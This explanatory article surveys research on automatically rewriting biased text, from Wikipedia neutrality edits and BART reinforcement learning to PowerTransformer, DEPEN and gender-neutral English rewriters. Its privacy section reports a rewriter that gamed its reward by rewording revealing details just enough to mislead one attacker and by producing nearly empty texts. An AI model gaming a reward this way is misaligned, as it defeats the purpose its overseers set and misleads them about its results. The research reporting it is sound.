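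Some of those wrong answers may have been reasonable. Two people chose the same word 41% of the time, so they agreed with each other more often than with the editor. In a sentence saying that some Christians "eschew orthodox theology", both the program and the crowd picked "eschew", which sounds negative. The editor had changed "orthodox" to "mainstream trinitarian", apparently because calling one theology orthodox favors it over the others, a bias that takes some knowledge of the dispute to spot.

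### From 423,823 revisions to 181,496 pairs

Pryzant and colleagues took on the third step, rewording, which needs far more examples. They searched the history of English Wikipedia from 2004 to 2019 for comments that cited neutrality and found 423,823 revisions. To keep only changes that were probably about bias, they discarded revisions that

- changed more than one sentence,
- changed fewer than four characters or more than half of the words,
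- consisted mostly of proper nouns,
- corrected spelling or grammar,
- added references or links, or
- changed tables, punctuation or other non-text elements.

The researchers matched each old sentence with the most similar new one nearby, as measured by BLEU, and removed pairs of very unequal length. This left 181,496 pairs, which make up the Wiki Neutrality Corpus. The sentences average 28 words, of which the editor revised about four. The researchers also kept 385,639 neighboring sentences that the editors had left unchanged, as a sample of neutral text.

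The filters leave no edits that add a source, which is a natural way to deal with a contested claim on Wikipedia. A model trained on the corpus can therefore learn only to reword.

The researchers labeled 500 pairs by hand. Framing bias accounted for 57.7% and epistemological bias for 25.0%. Another 11.7% showed what they call demographic bias, meaning assumptions about a gender, race or other demographic group, as when "a lead programmer" spends "his" career in obscurity. The remaining 5.6% were noise (edits unrelated to neutrality).

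Neutrality edits were most common in articles on history, politics, philosophy, sports and language. Editors with less than a month's experience made 15% of neutrality edits, compared with 34% of edits in general. Pryzant and colleagues take this as a sign that newcomers leave neutralizing to others because it is hard.

### MODULAR: a detector that steers an editor

Their experiments used only the single-word edits, with 53,803 pairs for training, 700 for development and 1,000 for testing. They built two systems, MODULAR and CONCURRENT.

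MODULAR has a detector and an editor. The detector estimates the probability pᵢ that word i is biased:

pᵢ = σ(bᵢWᵇ + eᵢWᵉ + b)

Here bᵢ is a list of numbers that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, produces to represent the word in its context. A second list, eᵢ, encodes the clues that Recasens and colleagues used, such as whether the word is on a list of hedges. Training sets the weights Wᵇ and Wᵉ and the constant b, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Because bias varies by subject, the researchers also put a label for the article's topic in front of each sentence.

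The editor is an encoder-decoder that can either produce a new word or copy one from the input. Before training it on biased sentences, the researchers took neutral Wikipedia sentences, moved words by up to three places, dropped about a quarter of the words, and trained the editor to restore the originals. This taught it what neutral Wikipedia prose looks like.

The two parts meet in what the paper calls a join embedding:

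h′ᵢ = hᵢ + pᵢ · v

The editor represents word i as a list of numbers, hᵢ. The system multiplies a second list, v, by the detector's probability for that word and adds the result to hᵢ. The list v is the same for every word. If the detector gives "exposed" a probability of 0.9 in "John McCain exposed as an unprincipled politician" and the other words close to 0, "exposed" receives nearly all of v and the others almost none. During training, the editor learns to reword the words that receive most of v and copy the rest. In this sentence, MODULAR replaced "exposed" with "described".

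Because the detector highlights words by degree, the researchers could train it together with the editor, so that a bad rewrite also corrected the detector. When they froze the detector and passed its internal numbers to the editor in a more conventional way, exact match fell from 45.80% to 37.57%. MODULAR's editor writes out the whole sentence, so it can alter unmarked words, whereas the 2022 Arabic system could change only the words it had labeled.

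A person can also choose which words to change by replacing the detector's probabilities. One input sentence held a man responsible for an "assassination" and a "massacre". When the researchers selected "assassination", the system wrote "killing", and when they selected "massacre", it wrote "incident". The replacement may not make sense, as when the selected word "misapplied" became "shown" in a sentence about a term people had often misapplied to the clean-cut.

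### CONCURRENT and the weighted loss

CONCURRENT uses BERT as its encoder, and a decoder like MODULAR's writes the neutral sentence directly from BERT's output, with no separate detector. This makes it simpler to train, but users can't see which words it treated as biased or choose different ones.

Because a neutral sentence is mostly a copy of the biased one, a model can look good in training by learning only to copy. Pryzant and colleagues therefore weighted the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

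L = −Σ λᵢ log p(wᵢ) + c

The loss grows as the model's probability for each word wᵢ of the editor's version falls. The weight λᵢ is 1.3 if the word doesn't occur in the original sentence and 1 if it does. The term c discourages repetition. In the McCain headline only "described" is new, so its share of the total weight rises from 1/7 (14%) to 1.3/7.3 (18%).

The weighting has a mild effect, and none when the editor only deleted a word, because the new version then contains no new words. When the researchers added the system's components one at a time, the weighting raised exact match only from 24.01% to 24.10%, although BLEU improved by about a point. Training on neutral sentences raised exact match to 34.76%, and adding the detector raised it to 45.80%.

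### Results on Wikipedia sentences

Crowdworkers who had passed a test on recognizing bias compared each rewrite with its original, without knowing which was which. They scored bias and fluency from −2 to 2, where 0 means no difference from the original. Lower is better for bias, and higher is better for fluency. Change in meaning is again scored from 0 to 4.

| Version | Exact match | Fluency | Bias | Change in meaning |
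|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that deletes the word it flags | 38.19% | −0.25 | −0.32 | 1.11 |
| MODULAR | 45.80% | −0.08 | −0.47 | 1.00 |
| CONCURRENT | 44.87% | 0.13 | −0.42 | 0.76 |
| Wikipedia editor | 100% | −0.08 | −0.55 | 1.13 |

MODULAR removed more bias, while CONCURRENT stayed closer to the original meaning and read slightly better, so neither was clearly better overall. The meaning scores are the least reliable, because raters agreed much less about meaning (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than about bias (0.51) or fluency (0.65).

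Editors often fixed a sentence by deleting one word, so a program that does only this reproduced their version 38% of the time, compared with about 24% for the best existing systems. But raters found its output less fluent than the original sentences and more biased than the output of either new system.

Finding the word to change was easier than replacing it. MODULAR's detector picked the word the editor had changed 75.9% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the 2013 method retrained on the larger corpus. Crowdworkers scored 54.3%, up from 37% in 2013 but well below the detector. Only 46% of rewrites reproduced the editor's sentence, and the gap between that figure and the detector's accuracy comes largely from the choice of replacement.

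Exact match understates how well that choice worked. About a third of the 50 errors described earlier were valid neutralizations that differed from the editor's. If that sample is typical, MODULAR's real success rate was near 64%, though this estimate is rough because the sample is small and the researchers were judging their own systems.

In another 38% of the errors, the model had changed nothing. For example, an editor replaced the flattering "upgraded" with "changed" in a sentence about Hotmail accounts moving to Outlook.com, but the model kept "upgraded". Another 12% were garbled, such as "may may terrorism is still here" where the editor had written "may prove". A further 8% were faulty test items. The researchers also noticed that their models tended to delete words rather than replace them, a tendency probably learned from the editors' changes.

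### Headlines, partisan books and speeches

To test the systems outside Wikipedia, Pryzant and colleagues ran them on headlines from partisan news outlets, on partisan books and magazine articles, and on campaign speeches by Donald Trump. They had 1,800 raters judge 200 randomly chosen outputs.

| Text | System | Fluency | Bias | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | MODULAR | −0.46 | −0.51 | 1.17 |
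| News headlines | CONCURRENT | −0.14 | −0.39 | 0.75 |
| Partisan books and magazines | MODULAR | −0.04 | −0.51 | 0.88 |
| Partisan books and magazines | CONCURRENT | 0.00 | −0.18 | 0.50 |
| Trump speeches | MODULAR | −0.35 | −0.56 | 1.05 |
| Trump speeches | CONCURRENT | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.76 |

MODULAR reduced bias about as much as it had on Wikipedia, but its headlines and speeches read noticeably worse than the originals. CONCURRENT's effect on books and speeches was too small to distinguish from zero. It preserved meaning better than MODULAR, partly because it removed less of the biased language.

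In a headline beginning "Zuckerberg claims Facebook can", MODULAR replaced "claims" with "stated" and CONCURRENT replaced it with "says". Both edits remove the doubt that "claims" suggests. CONCURRENT made a more questionable edit to a sentence from the books, changing "Activists have filed a lawsuit" to "Critics have filed a lawsuit". It is hard to see why "critics" is a more neutral description of the people who sued.

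In the speeches, the systems changed "amazing Americans" to "Americans" or "some Americans". Both versions are less subjective, but a campaign speech is supposed to express an opinion, and an edited transcript would misquote the speaker. The results are useful as a test of whether the method transfers to new material, but they don't justify neutralizing speeches.

### When the loaded word is accurate

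"Exposed" in the McCain headline is biased if his lack of principle is a matter of opinion. But if a headline reported that an investigation had exposed a proven fraud, changing "exposed" to "described" would present an established fact as an opinion, which Wikipedia's policy also forbids.

The same edit can enforce Wikipedia's neutrality policy in one article and break it in another, depending on what reliable sources say. MODULAR receives only the sentence and a topic label, and CONCURRENT receives only the sentence, so neither has access to those sources. Pryzant and colleagues propose adding fact-checking so that a system would recognize true presuppositions and leave them unchanged.

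The editors in their corpus may know much that a model doesn't. In one original sentence, a new downtown "will bring back" something, and the editor changed this to "its promoters hope" it will. This is an exemplary neutral edit because it keeps the prediction and attributes it to the promoters. But the editor presumably knew that the promoters held this hope. A model that learned the pattern from the words alone could attribute opinions to people who never expressed them.

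### WIKIBIAS: edits longer than one word

About three in ten of the corpus's pairs are single-word edits, which Pryzant and colleagues say are probably among the simplest cases. Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021) set out to cover the rest in *WIKIBIAS*. They started with 691 million Wikipedia revisions, extracted 557,860 that cited neutrality, and filtered these down to 214,987 sentence pairs. They chose 4,099 of the pairs at random for annotation by hand.

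Two annotators matched the words in each old sentence to those in the new one. Two others labeled each change as framing, epistemological, demographic or not biased, and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Earlier work had relied on much less reliable labels. For instance, *Neural Based Statement Classification for Biased Language* (Hube and Fetahu, 2018) trained a classifier that was right 92% of the time when it labeled a statement biased. But Zhong and colleagues note that the crowdworkers who labeled its data had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.124, so the labels it learned to match were close to guesswork.

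The annotation revealed two weaknesses in the older approach. In 699 of the 4,099 pairs (17%), nothing the editor changed was biased, even though the comment had mentioned neutrality. Pryzant and colleagues had estimated the noise in their corpus at 5.6%. Also, 58% of the 3,593 biased passages the annotators found were longer than one word. For example, one sentence described support for nuclear power "in order to" meet emissions targets, which assumes that nuclear power would do so, though no single word is at fault. The editor wrote "which could help" instead.

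Zhong and colleagues then compared several rewriters on this harder material. Raters judged 100 sentences from each on the same scales as before.

| Version | Exact match | Fluency | Bias | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODULAR | 13.76% | −0.01 | −0.31 | 1.07 |
| CopyNet | 16.31% | −0.03 | −0.51 | 0.58 |
| BART | 17.84% | 0.02 | −0.59 | 0.75 |
| Wikipedia editor | 100% | 0.02 | −0.58 | 1.07 |

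CopyNet is an encoder-decoder that can copy words from its input. BART is a larger encoder-decoder that had already learned general English by repairing damaged text. Exact match is low for all the models, as expected with longer edits.

The ratings are more encouraging. BART removed as much bias as the editors did and changed the meaning less. MODULAR came last, but Zhong and colleagues used the published version, which was at a disadvantage because it had been trained only on single-word edits. Its low score could be due to its design or its training data.

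Zhong and colleagues also read 100 outputs from BART and MODULAR. In 30% the model had changed nothing, and in 12% the rewrite was more biased than the original. For example, BART shortened "himself or herself" to "himself". In their other example, BART replaced "Sadly" with "However". They say this makes the negative view more explicit, but many readers would find "However" milder.

Finding the biased passages also remained difficult. Their best model scored 48.3 on an F1 measure that counts only exact matches, and the detector from MODULAR, which can flag only one word, scored 26.2. The annotators scored 83.8, but they had seen the editor's new version next to the old one. The models saw only the old sentence, so these scores overstate the gap between annotators and models.

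The passage finder did much worse outside Wikipedia, although the paper describes its models as generalizing well to news and political speech. With partial matches counted, it scored 56.8 on Wikipedia and between 14.5 and 38.0 on six samples of headlines, books and debate speeches. In the speeches it tended to flag "I" and "we", which are signs of opinion in an encyclopedia but normal in a debate.

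### Training on rewards instead of editors' sentences

Madanagopal and Caverlee (2023), in *Reinforced Sequence Training based Subjective Bias Correction*, argued that training a model to imitate editors limits how well it can rewrite. They found that when the original text in the Wikipedia corpus had bias in several places, more than 15% of the editors' corrected versions were still biased. (*Do the Right Thing, Just Debias! Multi-Category Bias Mitigation Using LLMs* (2024) makes the same criticism.) Ordinary training also rewards a model for predicting the editor's next word, rather than for producing a sentence that is neutral, fluent and faithful to the original.

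They therefore trained in two stages. BART first learned from about 204,000 Wikipedia pairs, including multi-word edits. Then came reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a complete sentence, receives a score for it and becomes more likely to produce sentences that score well. The score has three parts:

R = αR_N + βR_S + γR_F

R_N is the probability that the output sentence is neutral, according to a classifier that Madanagopal and Caverlee built in 2022 from several kinds of text, including political speeches and product reviews. Because R_N depends only on the output, a model could get a high R_N by deleting the biased part of a sentence. R_S discourages this by measuring how similar the input and output are in meaning. R_F comes from a classifier trained to recognize grammatical English. The weights α, β and γ set the balance among the three scores.

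Ordinary similarity measures penalize changes of tone, so Madanagopal and Caverlee trained their own measure on the Wikipedia pairs to treat a biased sentence and its neutral version as having the same meaning. But if an editor removed a true accusation along with the bias, the measure is also trained to ignore that loss.

The training update follows a standard method called REINFORCE:

∇J = E[R(ŷ) ∇ log π(ŷ | x)]

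Here π(ŷ | x) is the probability that the model rewrites sentence x as ŷ. Each update raises the probability of the model's rewrites in proportion to their reward.

| Version | Neutrality score | Bias (raters) | Change in meaning (raters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, trained on pairs only | 52.51 | −0.42 | 1.12 |
| BART, after reinforcement learning | 66.48 | −0.49 | 1.19 |
| Wikipedia editor | 92.14 | not rated | not rated |

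The 14-point rise in neutrality is less impressive than it seems, because the score apparently comes from the same classifier that supplied the reward. A model rewarded by a classifier during training will usually score well on it. Human raters saw a much smaller improvement, 0.07 on a scale from −2 to 2, and thought the meaning had changed slightly more.

The two additional rewards kept BART's output closer to the input, with almost the same neutrality score. Similarity to the input, measured by BERTScore (which compares the vectors of the words), was 82 with the neutrality reward alone and 95 with all three rewards.

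The comparison with older systems is harder to trust. Madanagopal and Caverlee list neutrality scores of 38.19 for word deletion and 45.80 for the join-embedding system. Pryzant and colleagues had reported the same numbers as exact-match percentages for deletion and MODULAR on another test set, so the scores seem to come from that paper and not from the classifier.

A separate test used 331 WIKIBIAS sentences with bias in more than one place. After rewriting, an automatic tagger found bias in 37% of the join-embedding system's sentences and 18% of those from BART with reinforcement learning. Madanagopal and Caverlee give no figure for BART without reinforcement learning, so the improvement may come as much from the larger model and its multi-word training data as from the reinforcement learning.

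Their own examples show that rewording a sentence can remove information. They contrast the biased statement that acetaminophen is "the most dangerous" over-the-counter pain medication with a neutral one that describes it only as a pain medication sold over the counter. The neutral sentence omits the danger. Another of their neutral examples reports that a 2013 radio program presented studies on how many people the drug had killed. This version keeps the warning and attributes it to a source, which is closer to Wikipedia's policy. But writing such a sentence requires the source, and these rewriters had only the sentence they were rewriting.

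## Changing how a person is portrayed, 2020 to 2021

The systems trained on Wikipedia edits were supposed to remove a writer's attitude and keep the facts. *PowerTransformer* (Ma, Sap and colleagues, 2020) addresses a task in which some of the facts have to change. For example, it aims to rewrite "Mey daydreamed about being a doctor", which makes Mey look passive, as "Mey pursued her dream to be a doctor".

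Replacing "he" with "they" doesn't change what the person in a sentence does. But when a sentence says that Mey daydreams about a medical career, the bias lies in what she does, so a faithful paraphrase such as "Mey dreamed of a medical career" would preserve it. Ma and colleagues therefore let a rewriter change the event, but it should avoid unnecessary changes of meaning. It is hard to decide which changes are necessary, because pursuing a medical career is different from daydreaming about one.

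### A lexicon of active and passive verbs

PowerTransformer measures how passive a character seems using connotation frames, which record what a verb implies beyond what it states. Rashkin, Singh and Choi (2015) introduced them in *Connotation Frames*, and Sap, Prasetio and colleagues (2017) added power and agency in *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films*. Power is authority over somebody else in the sentence, so a man who "implores" a tribunal has less power than the tribunal. Agency is how decisive a person seems and how far they drive their own story. Somebody who "waits" has little agency, while somebody who "determines" things has a lot. PowerTransformer changes only agency, not power.

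Three crowdworkers labeled each of about 2,000 verbs as high, moderate or low in agency. They saw each verb with placeholders ("X rescued Y") so that a character's gender couldn't influence them. Pairs of workers chose the same label 51% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.27. Most disagreements were between neighboring labels, since agreement rises to 94% if "moderate" counts as a match for either extreme. The lexicon is therefore reasonable for verbs with clearly high or low agency but unreliable for the many in between.

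The lexicon method also ignores context. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020) gives an example in which the method assigned gay people high agency because "homosexual" appeared in the subject of "violate". The full subject was "homosexual relationships", and the sentence did not show anyone in control.

When Sap and colleagues applied the lexicon to 772 film scripts, they found that male characters had more agency than female characters, even after accounting for how much text each character had. PowerTransformer was designed to correct this bias.

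### Masking verbs and boosting their replacements

Nobody had a parallel corpus of passive sentences and their active versions, so Ma and colleagues trained on two substitute tasks. Their model is an encoder-decoder based on GPT, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2018. A program looks up each training sentence's verbs in the lexicon, labels the sentence with the agency level most of them have, and blanks out the verbs with that level. The model receives the blanked sentence with a marker for positive, neutral or negative agency.

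In the reconstruction task, the model has to restore the original sentence. Given "Mey ___ about being a doctor" and the negative marker, it should learn to write "daydreamed". The researchers used 10,721 sentences from short everyday stories for this. Reconstruction alone would teach the model little more than filling blanks, so they added 45,000 pairs of paraphrases from film and television subtitles. Here the model sees one sentence of the pair with its verbs blanked and has to write the other, and the marker gives the agency of the sentence it has to write. Training minimizes the sum of the two errors:

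L = L_reconstruction + L_paraphrase

To rewrite a sentence, the user sets the marker to the desired level. The system also makes verbs of that level more likely as it writes:

P(yᵢ) = softmax(lᵢ + β · A · w)

Here lᵢ holds the model's raw score for every word in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A is a table of each word's agency from the lexicon, and w selects the column for the target level. β sets the strength of the boost, and Ma and colleagues used β = 5. If the table contains only zeros and ones, this β multiplies a listed verb's odds relative to an unlisted word by e⁵, or about 148.

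On development data, a model trained only on paraphrases reached the target agency in 30% of sentences. Adding reconstruction raised this to 77%, and boosting raised it to 89%.

### Agency against similarity

Ma and colleagues compared their system with two others on rewriting sentences from high to low agency or the reverse. The first, PPLM, uses a classifier to push a language model toward a style as it generates text. The second, a back-translation system, translates a sentence into French and back into English in the desired style. Agency accuracy is the share of outputs that have the target level according to the lexicon, and BERTScore again measures similarity to the input.

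| System | Agency accuracy | BERTScore | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | .13 | .95 | 106.12 |
| Back-translation | .88 | .83 | 91.22 |
| PowerTransformer | .86 | .96 | 95.19 |

PPLM kept the meaning largely because it failed to change the agency. Back-translation changed the agency by ignoring the input. For example, it turned "Allie was failing science class" into "do you want me?", which counted as a success because the lexicon rates it as high in agency. PowerTransformer came close to the best score on agency and had the best on similarity, so it seems to avoid the trade-off between changing a text and keeping its meaning.

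Both scores overstate how well it works, though, because the lexicon used to measure agency also supplied the verbs for the boost. Inserting a listed verb counts as a success even if the sentence makes no sense.

The similarity score has a different weakness, which is that it can stay high when one changed word alters the meaning. PowerTransformer changed "Allie was failing science class" to "Allie was taking science class". BERTScore averages over the words, so if the four unchanged words matched perfectly and the two verbs matched at only 0.7, the average would still be 0.94, even though the rewrite omits that Allie was failing. In another example, "After the party I headed home" became "after the party i stayed home".

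BLEU had the same weakness in the tests by Pauli and colleagues. The *BERTScore* (2019) paper itself reports a high score for a translation with "Tuesday" in place of "Monday". In *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), sentences with a single critical error, such as a word replaced by its opposite, still averaged 0.85.

Ma and colleagues took 100 test sentences, rewrote each for all three agency levels, and had three people judge every pair of competing outputs. On agency, raters preferred PowerTransformer to both older systems and to its own version without boosting. On meaning, they always preferred it to back-translation and less clearly to PPLM, which sometimes left the sentence unchanged. But they judged that the version without boosting kept the meaning better than the full system, a difference that BERTScore had not shown in development, where both scored .96.

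Perplexity was also a poor guide to fluency. Back-translation had the best perplexity of the three systems, but raters marked 63% of its outputs as gibberish, compared with 3% to 7% for the others. The raters agreed with each other 75% of the time (alpha 0.52).

### Correcting a bias or rewriting the story

Ma and colleagues then ran the system on the narration in 767 English film scripts. Of the 16,763 characters whose gender they could infer from names and words such as "waitress", 68% were men. They rewrote only the sentences about women, aiming to portray them with more agency.

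The stated goal was to bring women's agency closer to men's, but the system overshot. Ma and colleagues measured the link between gender and agency with a logistic regression. In the original scripts, the coefficient for positive agency was 1.2, so a character one standard deviation above average had about 3.3 times the average character's odds of being a man. After rewriting, the coefficient was −62.6, which suggests that high agency had become an almost perfect sign that a character was a woman. They present this as a successful reversal of the bias, but it left a large gap in the other direction instead of a balance. They also judged the result with the verb lexicon and did not ask readers whether the scenes still made sense.

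Editing verbs can't fix every imbalance. The scripts mentioned a female character in 27 passages on average and a male character in 34, and changing a verb doesn't change who appears in the story. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026), a study of older characters in stories written by language models, argues that a character can be described warmly and still depend on others to solve her problems. Changing "waited" to "demanded" in one line wouldn't make her solve them herself.

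Sap and colleagues found a pattern of bias across hundreds of films, but that doesn't make any particular passive verb a mistake. A screenwriter may have a woman wait because the plot needs her to, or out of habit, and the program can't distinguish the two. On the project's web page, *Controllable Debiasing*, Ma and colleagues call the film experiment a pilot study and say that nobody should rewrite an entire film automatically without human supervision. They recommend a tool that shows authors the bias in their own drafts and suggests alternative portrayals. Leaving the decision to the author is right for fiction, where the author may change the events.

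In a news report or a biography, however, the more active verb may be false. Stahl, Spliethöver and Wachsmuth, who built a successor to PowerTransformer, warn in *To Prefer or to Choose?* (2022) that raising a person's agency could portray a victim as a perpetrator. They too want a human to check any rewritten text that people will read, although their main purpose was to produce balanced training data.

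### Hiding an attribute from a classifier

PowerTransformer needs a list of verbs that carry the bias. *Detect and Perturb* (He, Majumder and McAuley, 2021) had no such list for letters of reference, where words like "lovely" and "adorable" reveal an applicant's gender even without a pronoun. Its system, DEPEN, rewrites a sentence until a classifier can no longer recover the sensitive attribute.

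In the first stage, a BERT classifier trained to predict gender shows which words it relied on most, and the system masks them. In the second, BART writes a complete sentence from what remains. BART may well put a gendered word back, so the system steers it with a second quantity, which it tries to reduce:

L = −Σₐ (1/|C|) log p(a | x̃)

Here x̃ is the new sentence, C is the set of possible values of the attribute, and p is the classifier's probability for each value a. With two genders, the loss is lowest (0.69) when the classifier gives each a probability of 0.5. If it gives one gender a probability of 0.92, the loss is 1.30. The system repeatedly adjusts the internal numbers of BART's decoder to lower the loss, and BART then continues writing from the adjusted state.

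He and colleagues tested this on letters for 18,865 applicants to a graduate program in computer science. They measured whether a classifier could still predict gender, how much of the original wording survived (BLEU against the input), and whether another classifier could still predict the admission decision.

| Version | Gender predicted correctly | BLEU against the original | Admission predicted correctly |
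|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.5% | 100 | 63.2% |
| Replacement rules ("she" to "they") | 74.0% | 88 | 63.3% |
| DEPEN, masking only | 75.5% | 44 | 61.7% |
| DEPEN, steering only | 50.0% | 8 | 58.7% |
| DEPEN, both stages | 51.6% | 64 | 63.0% |

Unlike replacing pronouns, the full system brought gender prediction close to chance. The admission column is a weak test of whether the letter's useful content survived. The steering-only version wrote nonsense such as "A class almost one third time I got on the topic", yet the classifier still predicted admission correctly 58.7% of the time.

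Much of the signal about nationality remained. Classifier accuracy fell from 74.9% to 52.4%, which the paper groups with its other results of "around 0.5". But there were four nationality groups, so chance accuracy would be about 25% if the groups were equal in size.

The examples show that DEPEN's rewriting can change the meaning. One letter says that a course "made this lovely girl really popular in classroom", which DEPEN changed to "made this young student really shine in classroom", so the compliment is about doing well instead of being popular. In another sentence it replaced "adorable" with "praiseworthy", which is arguably an improvement, but it also changed "Her" to "Heragur's", an invented name. In a second test, on hiding the genre of book reviews, it changed a reader who "didn't really get" a children's book into one who doesn't "really like" it.

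He and colleagues acknowledge that removing bias may also remove meaningful content or subtly alter a sentence. They also acknowledge that a malicious user could run the method in reverse to strengthen the bias. They advise against using it as a "black box" and, like Ma and colleagues, prefer that a person check the output, for example a letter writer revising their own draft.

### What followed, 2022 to 2026

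Stahl and colleagues replaced the fixed verb labels with a classifier that predicts a verb's agency and power from its sentence. On film summaries, PowerTransformer had the higher agency accuracy under the old lexicon measure, .544 against .448, but six human annotators ranked the new system better. Its average rank among three systems was 1.67 for agency and 1.69 for meaning, against 1.96 and 2.15 for PowerTransformer. This is direct evidence that the lexicon was a poor measure of rewrites. The new system still produced odd rewrites. When asked to give more agency and power to Johnny, who is enraged at how two men treat Ginny, it wrote that he "defend them".

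Researchers still use connotation frames to measure portrayal, as *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) does for Wikipedia's accounts of wars. In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, Wan and Chang (2024) studied language models' own writing with a trained classifier, which identified assertive and helping sentences correctly 91.69% of the time, compared with 46.65% for matching words against lists. They used the classifier to find the helping sentences in biographies, reviews and reference letters by ChatGPT, Llama 3 and Mistral, and had each model make those sentences more assertive.

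In five of nine combinations of model and text type, this gave the smallest differences between demographic groups. In three, it left larger differences than before. In Mistral's reviews of professors, the share of assertive sentences rose from 48% to 65% for white men and from 38% to 51% for Black women, which widened the gap. The rewrites also added claims. A professor who "goes out of her way" to help students became one who was "implementing effective teaching strategies". These professors were imaginary, but the same change in a letter about a real professor would add an unsupported claim.

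Work on hiding attributes has continued in research on both fairness and privacy. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, replaced the explicit gender markers in 8,992 letters for a medical residency program and could still predict gender with up to 68% accuracy. Always guessing "man" would do as well, because 69% of the letters were for men. Masking the words that best predicted gender lowered accuracy by at most 5.5% and macro F1, which weights both genders equally, by at most 2.7%.

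In privacy research, language models now do both the rewriting and the guessing. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) has a large model alternate between rewriting a text and trying to infer the writer's age, gender or location from the result, then trains a small model on the record of these attempts. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, trained such a small model with reinforcement learning and found a flaw that could also affect a system like DEPEN. When they penalized the rewriter only if the attacking model guessed correctly, the rewriter learned to leave the revealing detail in the text and reword it just enough to mislead that attacker, so a stronger attacker could still recover the information.

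They fixed this by penalizing any confident guess, right or wrong. They also had to reject outputs that scored below a minimum for readability and meaning, and outputs shorter than half the original, because the model had learned to produce nearly empty texts, which reveal nothing. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model removed more private information than rewriters based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from 2025, and its overall balance between privacy and meaning was comparable or better.

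## Gender-neutral English by rule and by trained model, 2021 to 2024

In the reference letters that DEPEN rewrote, many words besides pronouns revealed the applicant's gender, so replacing "she" with "they" was not enough to hide it. Often, though, a writer only wants to avoid stating anyone's gender, for example in a job advertisement or in a translation from Turkish, which uses one pronoun for both "he" and "she". In English this mostly means changing pronouns, a few nouns and some verbs.

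The pronouns are harder to replace than they look, because the neutral forms keep apart uses that the gendered forms merge:

| Use | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | he | she | they |
| Object | him | her | them |
| Before a noun | his | her | their |
| Standing alone | his | hers | theirs |
| Reflexive | himself | herself | themselves |

"Her" is harder to replace than "his", because it is common both as an object ("them") and as a possessive ("their"), while "his" seldom stands alone ("theirs"). "He's" is also ambiguous, since it can mean "he is" ("they're") or "he has" ("they've").

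A program must also find every verb whose subject is "he" or "she". The subject may come after the verb, as in "Does she know?", or several words before it. In "She sings in the shower and dances in the dark", "she" is the subject of both verbs, so both must change.

### Making sentence pairs by rule

To make up for the lack of natural sentence pairs, Sun and colleagues ran a set of rules on a large amount of text and trained a model on the results. The rules worked in four steps:

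1. A pattern search went through 100 million Wikipedia sentences and kept the 15 million that contained only masculine or only feminine pronouns.
2. The program replaced words that have a single neutral equivalent, such as "she" with "they" and "mankind" with "humanity".
3. A parser found the verbs whose subject was "he" or "she", and a list of rules put them in the plural.
4. For each ambiguous pronoun, the program wrote the sentence with every possible replacement. It kept the version to which GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, gave the lowest perplexity.

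For "This pen belongs to her", the last step compares "This pen belongs to their" with "This pen belongs to them". The first ends in the middle of a phrase, so GPT-2 should give it a much lower probability.

Sun and colleagues then trained a Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on these pairs. Three in ten training examples were sentences without gendered words, paired with themselves, which taught the model when to copy a sentence unchanged. They also swapped the gender of masculine and feminine sentences while keeping the same neutral target, so that "his dream" and "her dream" both led to "their dream".

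The test set had 500 sentences drawn equally from Twitter, Reddit, news articles, movie quotes and jokes. Half were masculine and half feminine, and each had a neutral version written by hand. Returning these sentences unchanged gives a word error rate of 12.40%. The rules reduced it to 0.63% and the trained model to 0.99%, so the model did slightly worse than the rules that had produced its training data.

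Nearly three-quarters of the rules' mistakes involved pronouns or verbs. In the sentence about singing, the parser missed the second verb, and the rules produced "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark". The model got that sentence right. Fewer than half of its mistakes involved pronouns or verbs, and nearly half involved spaces, emojis and symbols, as when it wrote "theirjob" in a headline about a soccer manager. It was trained on clean Wikipedia text, and it did better on movie quotes and jokes than on social media posts.

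Sun and colleagues count it in the model's favor that a smaller share of its mistakes were grammatical, but the model made more mistakes overall. Grammatical mistakes made up half of the model's 0.99% error rate and three-quarters of the rules' 0.63%. Both come to about 0.5%, so the rules and the model were probably about equally good at the grammar.

Both the rules and the model did worse on feminine sentences than on masculine ones. The rules had trouble because GPT-2 sometimes chose wrongly between "their" and "them" when replacing "her". Sun and colleagues attribute the model's difficulty to its training data, since about 70% of the gendered Wikipedia sentences were masculine. They had added the switched sentences to correct this imbalance, but expected that more feminine sentences that were written naturally would have helped.

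### A model that beat its own rules

In the same year, Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov (2021) presented a similar, independently developed system in *NeuTral Rewriter*. Their rules use a parser, not a language model, to choose between "them" and "their". After replacing the pronouns, they run the sentence through LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, which corrects "they works" to "they work".

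Users can also have the program replace gendered nouns, following guidelines from the European Parliament. "Chairwoman" becomes "chairperson" and "freshman" becomes "first-year student". Some feminine nouns are replaced with the masculine form, such as "actress" with "actor" and "heroine" with "hero", which is neutral only if readers take "actor" to include women.

Vanmassenhove and colleagues ran their rules on about 2.26 million Reddit sentences and trained a Transformer of the same design on the output in about six hours. They used three test sets, for which a linguist wrote the neutral versions: 3,167 artificial sentences about people in various occupations (WinoBias+), 500 film and television subtitles, and 500 Reddit sentences. The table shows their word error rates below those of Sun and colleagues.

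| Test set | Unchanged | Rules | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 12.40% | 0.63% | 0.99% |
| WinoBias+ | 8.76% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Subtitles | 14.09% | 0.45% | 0.18% |
| Reddit | 11.02% | 0.52% | 0.02% |

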